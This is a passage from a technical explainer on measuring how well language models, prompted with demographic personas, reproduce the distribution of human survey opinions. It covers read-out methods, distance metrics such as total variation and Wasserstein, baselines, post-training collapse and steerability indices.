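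Part of the gap also comes from the small number of letters. Even 30 perfect draws from the true human distribution miss it by 0.115 on average. If that error combines with GPT-4's other errors as independent errors usually do, perfect draws from GPT-4's own stated percentages would score roughly √(0.229² + 0.115²) = 0.256, which would account for about half of its gap. A longer sequence would reduce the counting error, but Zhao and colleagues found that two models' samples drifted further from the target in replies longer than about 1,000 draws.

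On the benchmark's OpinionQA and book questions, crowdworkers who estimated a group's answers scored 0.250 and GPT-4's stated percentages scored 0.204, where lower is better. Meister and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because people are known to be bad at guessing what members of the other party think.

### Replications on newer models

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison between token probabilities and stated percentages on the same three datasets with six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With persona prompts, the average total variation distance was 0.288 for stated percentages, and their combined scores imply about 0.51 for token probabilities. As with GPT-4, the newer models' stated percentages were closer to the target than their token probabilities, which still did worse than uniform guessing did in the original benchmark (0.363).

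Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared stated percentages with repeated sampling on three surveys. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, the strongest models from five families averaged 81.1% with stated percentages and 64.0% with repeated samples. The comparison is a little unfair to sampling, because the researchers drew only five answers per question. If a model had a 50% chance of choosing an option, its share of five draws would typically be off by 22 percentage points. Sampling sometimes did better, as with the small model OLMo-2-7B on OpinionQA.

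Adding the group to the prompt made little difference to these scores. The average score for stated percentages was 80.1% without a persona and 81.1% with one. Correcting the output helped more. Kambhatla and colleagues trained a simple regression to predict human percentages from a model's percentages, and this improved the match in about 95% of settings. As few as one to ten human distributions were enough to train it. The corrected score describes the model and the regression together, so an evaluator should also report the uncorrected score.

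Stated percentages spread answers somewhat too evenly, while token probabilities concentrate them far too much. Liu and colleagues measured this spread on a scale from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (equal shares). Human answers averaged 0.75, stated percentages 0.85 and token probabilities 0.32.

A model that gives every option a similar percentage can score well when a population's answers are evenly spread. When OLMo-3.1-32B stated percentages with no persona, Mongolia was its second-closest match among 66 countries and regions, with a score of 0.888 out of 1, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are so evenly spread that equal percentages for every option would have scored 0.863. For the United States, equal percentages would have scored 0.800 and the model scored 0.892, which is better evidence that it captured something about the country.

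In tests on the World Values Survey with persona prompts, three open models' stated percentages and token probabilities also gave different top answers on 37% of questions. Neither method was clearly better at finding the most common human answer, so the advantage of stated percentages is mostly that they better match the shape of the human distribution.

Liu and colleagues propose taking a weighted average of the token probabilities and the stated percentages. If the token probabilities are 90% for A and 10% for B, and the stated percentages are 40% and 60%, a weight of 0.4 on the token probabilities gives A 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%, and B 40%. The mixture keeps the model's top answer by token probability but is less lopsided. Compared with the stated percentages alone, it raised agreement with that top answer from 71.6% to 95.6% across their six models, but it also raised the distance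 from human answers from 28.8% to 33.8%. The mixture is a reasonable compromise for someone who cares about what the model will answer, but the stated percentages alone were better for estimating public opinion.

### Refusals and written answers

Many surveys let respondents decline to answer, and models sometimes decline too. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the opinion distribution and report them separately. In the gun example, the letters A to D had a combined probability of 0.80. If option E, "Refused", has another 0.10, the opinion distribution stays the same and the refusal rate is 0.10 ÷ (0.80 + 0.10) = 11%. The refusal rate is needed because a model that refused nine times in ten could still get a perfect score from its remaining answers.

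A more awkward problem is that the first token may not be an answer. Suppose a model puts 0.97 on "I", as in "I can't speak for all Republicans", 0.02 on A and 0.01 on B. Dividing the probabilities of A and B by their sum gives 67% for A and 33% for B, which looks confident but is based on only 3% of the model's probability. Zhou and colleagues list the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers as a limitation of their measurements. Evaluators can guard against it by reporting the total probability on the answer letters and comparing the top letter with a sample of complete replies.

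Token probabilities are even harder to interpret when a model reasons at length before answering, because its reasoning may already have determined the answer by the time it gives the answer letter. Gu and colleagues note that the probabilities then describe the choice given that reasoning, not how the model's answers would vary if it started again. For these models, the evaluator needs either to have the model state percentages or to collect many complete replies.

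### Wording, option order and answer format

A persona prompt may work differently when it is reworded. Zhou and colleagues studied this with 57 attributes, such as age and risk tolerance, in pairs of small open models before and after post-training. For each attribute and type of task, they estimated how much post-training had multiplied the attribute's effect on the model's answers. They then tested whether multipliers estimated with one prompt wording could predict the effects with another. In all six pairs tested, multipliers estimated with the new wording predicted better than the old ones, even after the researchers rescaled the old ones to the right overall strength. In three pairs, the old multipliers predicted worse than a single multiplier for all attributes.

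The problem came mainly from rewording the instruction. When Zhou and colleagues changed only the worked examples in the prompt, the old multipliers were still useful in four of the six pairs. Evaluators can therefore swap examples more safely than they can rephrase the instruction.

The order of the options also affects the model's answers. In Gu and colleagues' tests, a model asked to pick at random from "left, right, up, down, fire" favoured "up", but it favoured "left" and "right" when "up" and "down" came first. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tried six orders for each of 158 OpinionQA questions on gender. All three models were sensitive to the order, but no single order was consistently best. Putting "Refused" first generally worsened the match with human answers.

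They also changed the answer format, which reversed the ranking of the models. Mistral 7B came closest to the American public when it chose from the original options or wrote freely, but was furthest away when it rated its agreement with each option on a scale. Gemma 12B showed the opposite pattern. The models were small and had no persona, so the size of the effect may differ for larger models or models with a persona.

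Part of the reversal occurs because the rating format measures something slightly different. Merzlyakova and colleagues turned each option into a statement, averaged the model's ratings of it, and divided each average by the sum of the averages. If a model's average agreement with four statements is 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting distribution is 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. But a model can agree with two incompatible statements, while a respondent choosing one option cannot. Averaging also tends to flatten the distribution, and human answers are fairly flat. A better score in this format is therefore weak evidence that a model understands public opinion better.

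### Choosing a method and repeating the test

The best read-out method depends on the purpose of the study. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used stated percentages because they performed best in Meister and colleagues' benchmark. That is a sound reason when the goal is to estimate opinion, but a poor one when the goal is to study what a chatbot tells its users.

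| Purpose | Read-out method | Check to add |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how a group's opinions divide | Stated percentages | Score equal shares for every option as a baseline |
| Predicting what users will see | Many complete replies, with the product's own settings | Report refusals and replies that fit no option |
| Studying an open model, or one fine-tuned on answer distributions | Token probabilities | Report the total probability on the answer letters |
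| Creating simulated respondents | One reply for each of many different profiles, or software draws from stated percentages | Compare the spread of answers with that of real people |

Whichever method the evaluator chooses, one prompt is not enough. A workable procedure is:

1. Write at least three persona prompts before seeing any scores, using different forms such as QA, BIO and PORTRAY.
2. Ask each question with the options in the survey's order and again in reverse. Reversing keeps a scale such as "a great deal" to "not at all" intact, while shuffling would break it up.
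3. Run the default model through the same option orders and read-out method, so that the only difference is the persona.
4. Score every combination separately, then report the average and the range.

A test with 100 questions, four groups, three wordings and two orders takes 2,400 calls if the model states percentages, plus 200 for the default model. Collecting 30 separate replies to each prompt instead takes 78,000 calls in total. Evaluators on a small budget would probably do better to cut questions than to use only one wording.

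An evaluator who wants to use only the best wording should choose it using a separate set of questions. Choosing it on the test questions makes every model look better than it is, and favours models whose results vary most across wordings. Suppose Model X has errors of 0.22, 0.27 and 0.35 with three wordings, and Model Y has errors of 0.25, 0.26 and 0.27. X has the lower error when each model is given its best wording, but Y has the lower average, at 0.26 against 0.28. A researcher who controls the prompt, and has confirmed the best wording on other questions, could reasonably choose X. Y is the safer choice for a product whose users will phrase requests in their own ways.

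## Scoring how well the answers match a group

After recording a model's opinion distribution, an evaluator needs to measure how far it is from the group's. Researchers use several measures, and the choice between them can determine whether conditioning appears to have helped.

### Three measures of distance

Call the two distributions P and Q, and number the answer options from 1 to N. **Total variation distance** adds up the differences option by option and halves the total:

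TV = ½ × Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common.

**Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JS = ½ × Σ P(i) × log₂(P(i) / M(i)) + ½ × Σ Q(i) × log₂(Q(i) / M(i))

The Jensen-Shannon divergence also runs from 0 to 1, but a gap of a few percentage points adds more to it on a rare option than on a common one. Published figures aren't always comparable. Some researchers use natural logarithms, which lowers the maximum to 0.69. Others report the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which turns a divergence of 0.04 into a distance of 0.20. Both are abbreviated JSD. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses the abbreviation for the divergence, while *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026)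 uses it for the distance.

**1-Wasserstein distance**, also called earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share of answers moved times the number of steps along the scale. For options in a fixed order, it follows from the cumulative shares:

W = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, for k = 1 to N − 1

F(k) is the share of answers on option k or an earlier one. The sum stops at N − 1 because both cumulative shares reach 1 at the last option. On the ten-point scales in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the sum has nine terms.

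Only the Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues show why this matters with an extreme case. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal", one model always answers "a fair amount", and another always answers "not at all". Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence are 1 for both models, although the first model is clearly closer. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second.

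If the options have no natural order, as in a list of countries, the Wasserstein distance depends on the arbitrary order in which they appear. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* therefore uses it only for questions with ordered options, and uses total variation for the rest. Wu and colleagues took a similar approach, with the Jensen-Shannon distance in place of total variation, and found that their conclusions held under either measure alone.

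Even on ordered questions, the Wasserstein distance treats all steps as the same size, so moving from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts as much as moving from "not too much" to "not at all". Some options also don't fit on the scale. Santurkar and colleagues leave out refusals and place a final option such as "Neither" at the average position of the others.

### A worked example

Santurkar and colleagues convert the Wasserstein distance into an alignment score:

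alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The overall score is the average over all the questions.

The table applies these measures to one question with four ordered options. All the distributions are invented.

| | A | B | C | D | Alignment | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
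| Group | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | | |
| Default model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Conditioned model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Uniform guess | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.833 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The conditioned model's cumulative shares after A, B and C are 0.9, 1 and 1, and the group's are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The differences add up to 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the score is 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.700.

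The persona slightly improved the match as measured by alignment, but worsened it as measured by total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence. The default model leaned toward the wrong end of the scale, and the persona moved its answers to the right end but put nearly all of them on one option. The Wasserstein distance rewards the move heavily and penalizes the concentration only lightly. When one distribution's cumulative shares are at least as high as the other's at every step, as they are here, the Wasserstein distance equals the difference between the two averages. With the options numbered 1 to 4, the group averages 2.0, the default model 3.0 and the conditioned model 1.1, so the models' distances from the group are 1.0 and 0.9. The score therefore includes no separate penalty for the conditioned model's loss of nearly all of the group's disagreement.

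Uniform guessing uses no information about the group, yet it beats both models on all three measures. An alignment of 0.700 on this question is worse than uniform guessing would score.

A fourth measure, chi-square divergence, divides each squared error by the human share:

χ² = Σ (model(i) − human(i))² / human(i)

An error of four percentage points on an option that 1% of people chose therefore counts fifty times as much as the same error on an option that 50% chose. In the worked example, χ² is 1.21 for the default model and 1.06 for the conditioned one, so by this measure the persona helped. Most of the default model's 1.21 comes from option D, which the model gave 40% although only 10% of the group chose it.

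Giarimpampa and colleagues found that the same data can look good under Jensen-Shannon divergence and bad under chi-square. They asked six older models, including GPT-4o, to reproduce the answers of 20 practitioners to a survey about handling security alarms. The models looked close to the humans when scored as 1 − JS, but most looked poor when scored as 1/(1 + χ²), and their ranking changed markedly. The researchers attribute this to the models getting the general shape right but giving too much probability to rare answers.

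Some of the contrast comes from how the divergences were converted into scores. The uniform guess in the worked example would get 0.96 on the first scale and 0.77 on the second. With 20 respondents, each person accounts for five percentage points, so chi-square puts the most weight on the shares that the survey estimates least accurately. If nobody chose an option and the model gives it any probability, chi-square is infinite. It seems best suited to large surveys where rare answers matter. For most steerability tests, alignment and total variation together are more useful, because a disagreement between them is a sign that the model has the right direction but the wrong spread.

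### The best of three prompts

To measure steerability, Santurkar and colleagues ask each question with the QA, BIO and PORTRAY prompts and keep the highest of the three alignment scores:

steerability = (1 / number of questions) × Σ max(alignment with QA, with BIO, with PORTRAY)

The formula takes the maximum inside the sum, so it can use a different prompt for each question, which inflates the score. Suppose there are three prompts. On each question, one scores 0.85 and the other two score 0.75, and each prompt scores highest on a third of the questions. Each prompt averages 0.783, but the formula gives 0.85. Nobody could get 0.85 in practice, because picking the best prompt for each question requires knowing how the group answered.

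The comparison also favors the conditioned model, which gets the best of three scores on each question while the default model gets only one attempt. A model that ignored the persona would still seem to improve if its answers varied with the wording of the prompt. If the three scores on a question vary randomly around the same average with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of them will exceed that average by about 0.04, so an improvement of that size is weak evidence of steerability. An evaluator who doesn't use a separate set of questions to choose a single prompt can at least give the default model three neutral wordings and keep its best score too.

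### What OpinionQA found

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues applied this formula to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, using 22 American demographic groups and 500 contentious questions. Every model except ada, a small OpenAI model, tended to match the groups somewhat better with a persona than without one. The gains were modest, and probably smaller than measured because the formula is generous. Each model usually improved by a similar amount for all groups, so those it had represented poorly by default were still behind afterwards. Text-davinci-002 had the smallest gap between groups after conditioning.

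To put the default scores in context, Santurkar and colleagues compared groups of people with one another. Each of the 60 groups in their data was closer to the general public than any of the nine models. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

Text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on one option, matched conservatives worst. Its default alignment was 0.661 with very conservative people and 0.721 with liberals. Santurkar and colleagues also compared it with an exaggerated version of each group, made by shifting most of the probability onto the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 matched the exaggerated liberals and moderates better than the real ones. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. An evaluator who checked only the most common answer would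 have concluded that the model represented Democrats very well.

Later work casts doubt on some of the differences between groups. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which asks about facts such as health insurance and employment. They shuffled the options and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for a position or letter. Models without post-training then gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions.

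A model that answers almost uniformly will match whichever group is most evenly divided, as with Mongolia in the World Values Survey. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in OpinionQA's surveys. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models without post-training best matched people who were poorer, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic, and that all the models poorly matched people who were widowed or over 65. The groups that matched best had the most even answers among the income, ideology and religious groups, while the widowed and over-65 groups had the least even answers among the marital and age groups. This also helps to explain why ada had the highest default alignment of the nine models with every income and ideology group for which Santurkar and colleagues print scores, since so weak a model is unlikely to have understood all of those groups best.

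Given these results, if a model scores higher for moderates than for conservatives, an evaluator can't conclude that it understands moderates better. The tests don't show that conditioning fails, though, because they used no personas.

### How later models do

More recent models can clearly beat a uniform guess, at least when they state percentages. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 59 four-option Pew questions about the economy. The targets were the American public and six groups, such as Republicans and people with high incomes. The models either answered in their own words as individual members of the group or stated the group's percentages. The table gives the average errors for one pair of models, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and the uniform guess.

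| | Answering as members: total variation | Answering as members: Wasserstein | Stating percentages: total variation | Stating percentages: Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B, no post-training | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Uniform guess | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

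Claude Opus 4.6's Wasserstein distance corresponds to an alignment of 0.911, compared with 0.806 for the uniform guess. It improves on models from 2023, but the survey dates from 2019, so its results may have been in the training data.

When answering as individual people, however, the post-trained OLMo model did much worse than a uniform guess, and worse than the model without post-training. In the other two pairs, the post-trained model also did worse than the one without post-training, although the smaller OLMo model was about level with the uniform guess by Wasserstein distance. Some of the error may come from the language model that sorted the written answers into Pew's four options, since it agreed only moderately well with a human expert (a kappa of 0.66). But sorting errors wouldn't explain the difference between the two kinds of model unless the sorting was much less accurate for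 one kind's answers.

The first row also shows the conflict from the worked example in real results. When the OLMo model without post-training answered as members of a group, it was no better than guessing by total variation but clearly better by Wasserstein distance. Three such models, each tested on seven targets, beat the uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance but only 11 by total variation. The two measures disagreed because the models' errors tended to fall on neighbouring options.

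Results for countries are less impressive. Liu and colleagues gave three open models personas from the 66 countries and regions of the World Values Survey. Alignment was 0.843 to 0.875 when measured from stated percentages and 0.765 to 0.804 when measured from token probabilities.

### Collapse onto the most common answer

A model collapses when it gives nearly all its probability to one answer although the group is divided, as the conditioned model does in the worked example. A simple check is to number the options 1 to 4 and compare the variance of the answers. The group's variance is 1.0 and the conditioned model's is 0.09. The default model's variance is also 1.0, like the group's, so this check doesn't show whether the answers are at the right end of the scale.

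Post-training probably causes much of the collapse, because its objective differs from that of pretraining. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to text that somebody wrote, so the model does best by spreading its probability over everything people write. Post-training often rewards replies that people prefer. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, a model that always gives A will earn more reward than one that gives A 60% of the time.

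The reward may also depend very little on which group the model is answering as. Developers often train a reward model to predict which replies people will prefer. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested reward models on OpinionQA and found that naming a demographic group had almost no statistically significant effect. Most of the reward models matched the groups better when no group was named. A language model trained on such scores would receive little extra reward for answering differently for different groups.

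Collapse lowers scores most on questions where people disagree. *SimBench* compared 13 models before and after post-training, and sorted the questions by how evenly people's answers were divided, from 0 for unanimity to 1 for equal shares. Post-training improved scores by up to 40 points out of 100 on the questions with the most agreement. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at about 0.8, and on the most divided questions post-training lowered scores. The group's answers in the worked example are at 0.92, well inside the range where scores fell.

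This comparison is imperfect because *SimBench* used token probabilities for the models without post-training and stated percentages for the others. Post-training also seems to have helped overall among models with more than about 10 billion parameters, partly because post-trained models follow instructions better. An evaluator who wants to estimate how a group's opinions divide should therefore use a strong post-trained model. One who wants a varied set of simulated respondents may do better with a model without post-training, although companies rarely release those versions of their best models.

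### Spectrum Tuning

*Spectrum Tuning* presents a post-training method meant to avoid collapse. The researchers collected more than 90 tasks that have no single right answer, such as predicting one person's survey responses, writing poems in a given form, or drawing numbers from a random distribution. They trained models on some of these tasks and kept the rest for testing. Each training example starts with a description of the task, followed by many outputs in random order. For a survey, the outputs are one person's answers, each preceded by its question. The model learns to predict only the outputs, not the description or the questions.

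The method works because the penalty for each output is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave that output. If 40% of the outputs are A, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of exactly 40%. From the first output, the model learns to match a population using only a description, and from later ones it learns to adjust to the outputs it has already seen. A fifth of the training examples leave out the description so that the model has to rely on the outputs.

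The researchers applied this training to three small open models and tested them on seven datasets from sources not used in training. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target was 0.083 with no post-training, 0.228 with the developers' own post-training and 0.069 with Spectrum Tuning. The developers' post-training made the match worse in 20 of 21 comparisons. Spectrum Tuning did better than no post-training in 10 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one.

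The improvement over no post-training is therefore small, and much of the practical benefit is that the models give valid answers more reliably. Without post-training, they put only about half of their probability on valid answers, while Spectrum Tuning raised this to over 90%. The researchers read all the distributions from token probabilities, which makes ordinary post-trained models look especially bad. Asking them to state percentages instead would probably have narrowed their gap with Spectrum Tuning. The retrained models were also generally worse than the developers' versions on standard tests of ability. Spectrum Tuning looks useful for building a survey simulator, but the tests don't show that it would make a better general assistant.

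The same researchers tested how well models used examples in the prompt to predict further answers. The developers' post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. It rarely hurt performance on ordinary tasks with right answers, so the weakness seems specific to cases where the prompt should override what the model would otherwise have said.

### Baselines for a group score

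An alignment of 0.85 may be excellent or worthless, depending on the questions. Comparing it with five baselines helps show how good it is. The table lists each baseline's score on the worked example, to which we add an invented general public whose answers are split 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2.

| Baseline | Alignment | Total variation | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | 0.667 | 0.4 | The persona brought it closer to the group |
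| Uniform guess | 0.833 | 0.2 | It knows something about how people answer |
| The group's majority answer, every time | 0.667 | 0.6 | It captures some of the group's disagreement |
| The general public | 0.900 | 0.1 | It knows something specific to the group |
| A second sample of 100 group members | about 0.95 | about 0.09 | Nothing, as this is roughly the best score to expect |

**Default model.** Besides the same option orders and read-out method, this needs the same number of attempts as the conditioned model.

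**Uniform guess.** *SimBench* builds this baseline into its score:

score = 100 × (1 − TV(model, humans) / TV(uniform, humans))

A perfect match scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse is negative. On the worked example, the default model would score −100 and the conditioned model −150. If the humans are evenly divided, the formula divides by zero, so *SimBench* uses the average distance for the whole dataset as the denominator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models tested, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. By the same formula, Claude Opus 4.6's average error on the economic questions would give a score of about 48, though those questions came from a single survey in one country.

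The uniform-guess baseline is particularly important for methods that average many predictions, because averaging flattens a distribution. Wu and colleagues had models generate many demographic profiles and viewpoints for each country, then averaged the predictions. On GlobalOpinionQA, this reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance to between 0.27 and 0.29, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 when the prompt gave only the country. Giving every demographic group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated share of the population. If the profiles are accurate, population weights should work better, so some of the gain may come from flatter predictions. Comparing the results with the uniform guess would help show whether it does.

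**Majority answer.** An evaluator needs the human data to find the group's most common answer, so this baseline is useful for comparison but not for prediction. In the worked example, the conditioned model scores only slightly higher than the baseline, with an alignment of 0.700 against 0.667, so it has captured little about the group beyond its most common answer.

An evaluator can compare the model's answers with those of **another human group**. The general public is the most demanding choice, because most groups resemble it on most questions. An opposing group is also useful, because if a model's "Republican" answers are as close to real Democrats' answers as to real Republicans', the persona has not produced a recognisably Republican distribution, however high the score. With several groups, an evaluator can also check whether the simulated groups are as far apart as the real ones. Grief-Albert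 and colleagues found that models without post-training shrank these distances to about 70% of their true size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them.

Some groups are also harder to simulate than others. In *SimBench*, scores were lower for specific groups than for whole populations, by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for politics and 1.2 for gender. *SimBench* chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop would probably be smaller on an ordinary survey.

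A second human sample from the same group provides a baseline, because two random samples rarely match exactly. With 100 people in each, the total variation between them in the worked example would average about 0.09, almost as large as the 0.1 distance between the group and the general public. Samples of that size can't reliably show whether a model has learned anything specific to the group from one question alone. With 1,000 people in each, the average falls to about 0.03. If the evaluator has individual answers, the easiest way to get this baseline is to split the respondents randomly in half and score one half against the other.

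### Why matching each question separately is not enough

All these scores treat each question separately. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in a group support policy X and 50 support policy Y. Among the real people, 40 support both, 40 support neither, 10 support only X, and 10 support only Y. Among 100 simulated people, 25 fall into each of these four categories. The simulation matches the group's answers to each question perfectly, with an alignment of 1 and a total variation of 0. But 80% of the real supporters of X also support Y, compared with only 50% of the simulated ones, so the simulation would mislead anyone using it to study which opinions go together.

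A marginal distribution is the distribution of answers to a single question. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* tests whether a model also reproduces the relations between answers to different questions. It compares two ways of conditioning Phi-3, a small, now obsolete Microsoft model. One is a persona prompt, and the other is OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 fine-tuned on Reddit posts with separate additional weights for each group. The ten groups are men, women, liberals, conservatives, two age groups, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. Each version answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times for each group.

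When each question was scored separately, OpinionGPT matched the real answers better than persona prompting did for eight of the ten groups. OpinionGPT moved the model's answers closer to the real ones for all ten groups, while persona prompting did so for every group except liberals. Persona prompting made the answers less varied than the default model's, which were already too uniform, while OpinionGPT often made them more varied than real people's. For liberals and conservatives, however, both methods produced too little variety.

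To test the relations between answers, the researchers averaged each group's answers to each question, leaving out 18 questions whose options had no order. For every pair of questions, they then calculated how strongly the averages rose and fell together across the ten groups. For example, if the groups that value family most also value authority most, the questions on family and authority have a high correlation. This gave one table of correlations for the real groups and one for each conditioning method. They compared each method's table with the real one by whether the same pairs had high and low correlations (pattern match, where 1 is perfect) and by the typical error in each correlation (where 0 is perfect).

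| | Pattern match | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Human averages, shuffled among the groups | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| One half of the human data against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Persona prompting did slightly better on the pattern and OpinionGPT on the size of the error, but these differences are tiny compared with how far both methods are from the human data. When the researchers grouped the questions into 12 topics, persona prompting did better on both measures, with a pattern match of 0.240 against −0.018 for OpinionGPT. So although OpinionGPT matched individual questions better, it was no better, and mostly worse, at reproducing how opinions fit together. This may be because OpinionGPT has separate weights for each group, which let the groups diverge, while persona prompting uses the same model for all of them.

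The experiment measures correlations between group averages, not between individuals' opinions. Each correlation is calculated from only ten groups, some of which overlap. Each simulated answer came from a separate call, so no simulated person answered more than one question. To test individuals, an evaluator can have each simulated respondent answer the whole questionnaire, keeping the earlier answers in the prompt, and then calculate the correlations across respondents. These simulations can make opinions too strongly correlated, as Bang and colleagues found with simulated Americans, which is the opposite of the failure in the policy example.

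## Scoring how far the model moves from its default, and what else changes

The scores in the previous section require human answers, but an evaluator can measure how far conditioning moves a model from its default without any. Miehling and colleagues built a benchmark that does this for 32 traits and opinions, including extraversion and utilitarianism.

### Steerability indices

The benchmark uses short statements from a dataset published by Anthropic. Each statement has a label for whether it expresses a trait or its opposite, and a figure for how confident the labelling model was. "I am cold and aloof", for example, counts against agreeableness. The test of one trait has four steps:

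1. Put k statements from one side of the trait into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), under the line "You abide by the following principles". The number k is the steering budget.
2. Show the model a different statement about the same trait and ask whether it is something the model would say. Record "yes" or "no", whichever has the higher probability.
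3. Repeat with equal numbers of statements for and against the trait, so that a model that always says "yes" scores 0.5.
4. Summarise the answers as a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a share between 0 and 1.

A beta distribution has two parameters, α and β. An answer that fits the trait adds 2 × (c − 0.5) to α, where c is the confidence in the statement's label, and any other answer adds the same amount to β. A statement with a confidence of 0.95 therefore adds 0.9, and one with a confidence of 0.5 adds nothing. The distribution's mean is α / (α + β), so an α of 28 and a β of 12 give 0.70. Step 2 discards some information because it counts a "yes" at 51% as much as a "yes" at 99%.

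The steerability indices compare the model's distribution before and after steering:

up = [W(default, top) − W(steered up, top)] / W(top, bottom)

down = [W(default, bottom) − W(steered down, bottom)] / W(top, bottom)

W is the Wasserstein distance. "Top" is the distribution the model would get if every answer fitted the trait, and "bottom" is the one it would get if none did. If we simplify top and bottom to points at 1 and 0, each index is the change in the average. Suppose a model's default average is 0.70, and steering raises it to 0.85 or lowers it to 0.30. The upward index is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, and the downward index is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. A negative index means the model moved the wrong way.

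Because the formula divides by the full range, a model that starts near one end cannot score high in that direction. The model in this example had only 0.30 of room above its default and 0.70 below. It covered similar shares of the available distance, 50% upward and 57% downward, but the formula makes it look nearly three times as steerable downward as upward. Llama-3-8b-instruct's default score for agreeableness was 0.978, which limits its upward index to about 0.02.

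Dividing by the available room instead would create a different problem, since with 0.02 of room a single different answer could change the result greatly. It seems best to report the index with the default score.

### Results and steerability curves

Miehling and colleagues tested six small models from 2024, all now obsolete. The table gives their average indices for personality traits and preferences with a single steering statement (k = 1). It omits the minus sign that the paper puts on downward scores.

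| Model | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| llama-3-8b-instruct | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| llama-3.1-8b-instruct | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| phi-3-medium-4k-instruct | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| granite-13b-chat-v2 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| granite-7b-lab | 0.07 | 0.19 |

When politics, ethics and attitudes to risk were included, llama-3-8b-instruct averaged 0.22 up and 0.56 down, and granite-7b-lab averaged 0.05 up and 0.16 down.

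Much of the asymmetry probably comes from the models' default scores. Llama-3-8b-instruct's default scores average 0.75 across the 32 traits, which leaves 0.25 of room upward and 0.75 downward. Its indices of 0.22 upward and 0.56 downward would then be about 88% and 75% of the available distance, so it may have been slightly easier to steer upward. This comparison is rough because the indices cover only some of the 32 traits. Granite-7b-lab started at an average of 0.68 and covered less than a quarter of the ample room it had in both directions, so its low scores do seem to reflect resistance to steering.

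A steerability curve plots the index against k. More statements generally moved a model further, and the curves of the more advanced models rose higher and flattened sooner. Miehling and colleagues suggest that these models can infer the intended behaviour from fewer statements, so the rest are redundant. Some curves turned back down as k grew, most noticeably for phi-3-medium. This may be because a long list of principles resembles a known attack, in which a user fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, and training against that attack also made the model resist the list. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models. An evaluator should try several values of k, because at a single value one model could be at its peak and another past it.

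The benchmark scores each trait separately, so it can't detect contradictions between them. By default, llama-3-8b-instruct scored 0.99 for being politically liberal and 0.58 for being politically conservative, although a consistent liberal would score close to 0 on the second. A score near 0.5 is hard to interpret because a model can get it by holding mixed views, answering at random or agreeing with everything.

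### Steering across political axes

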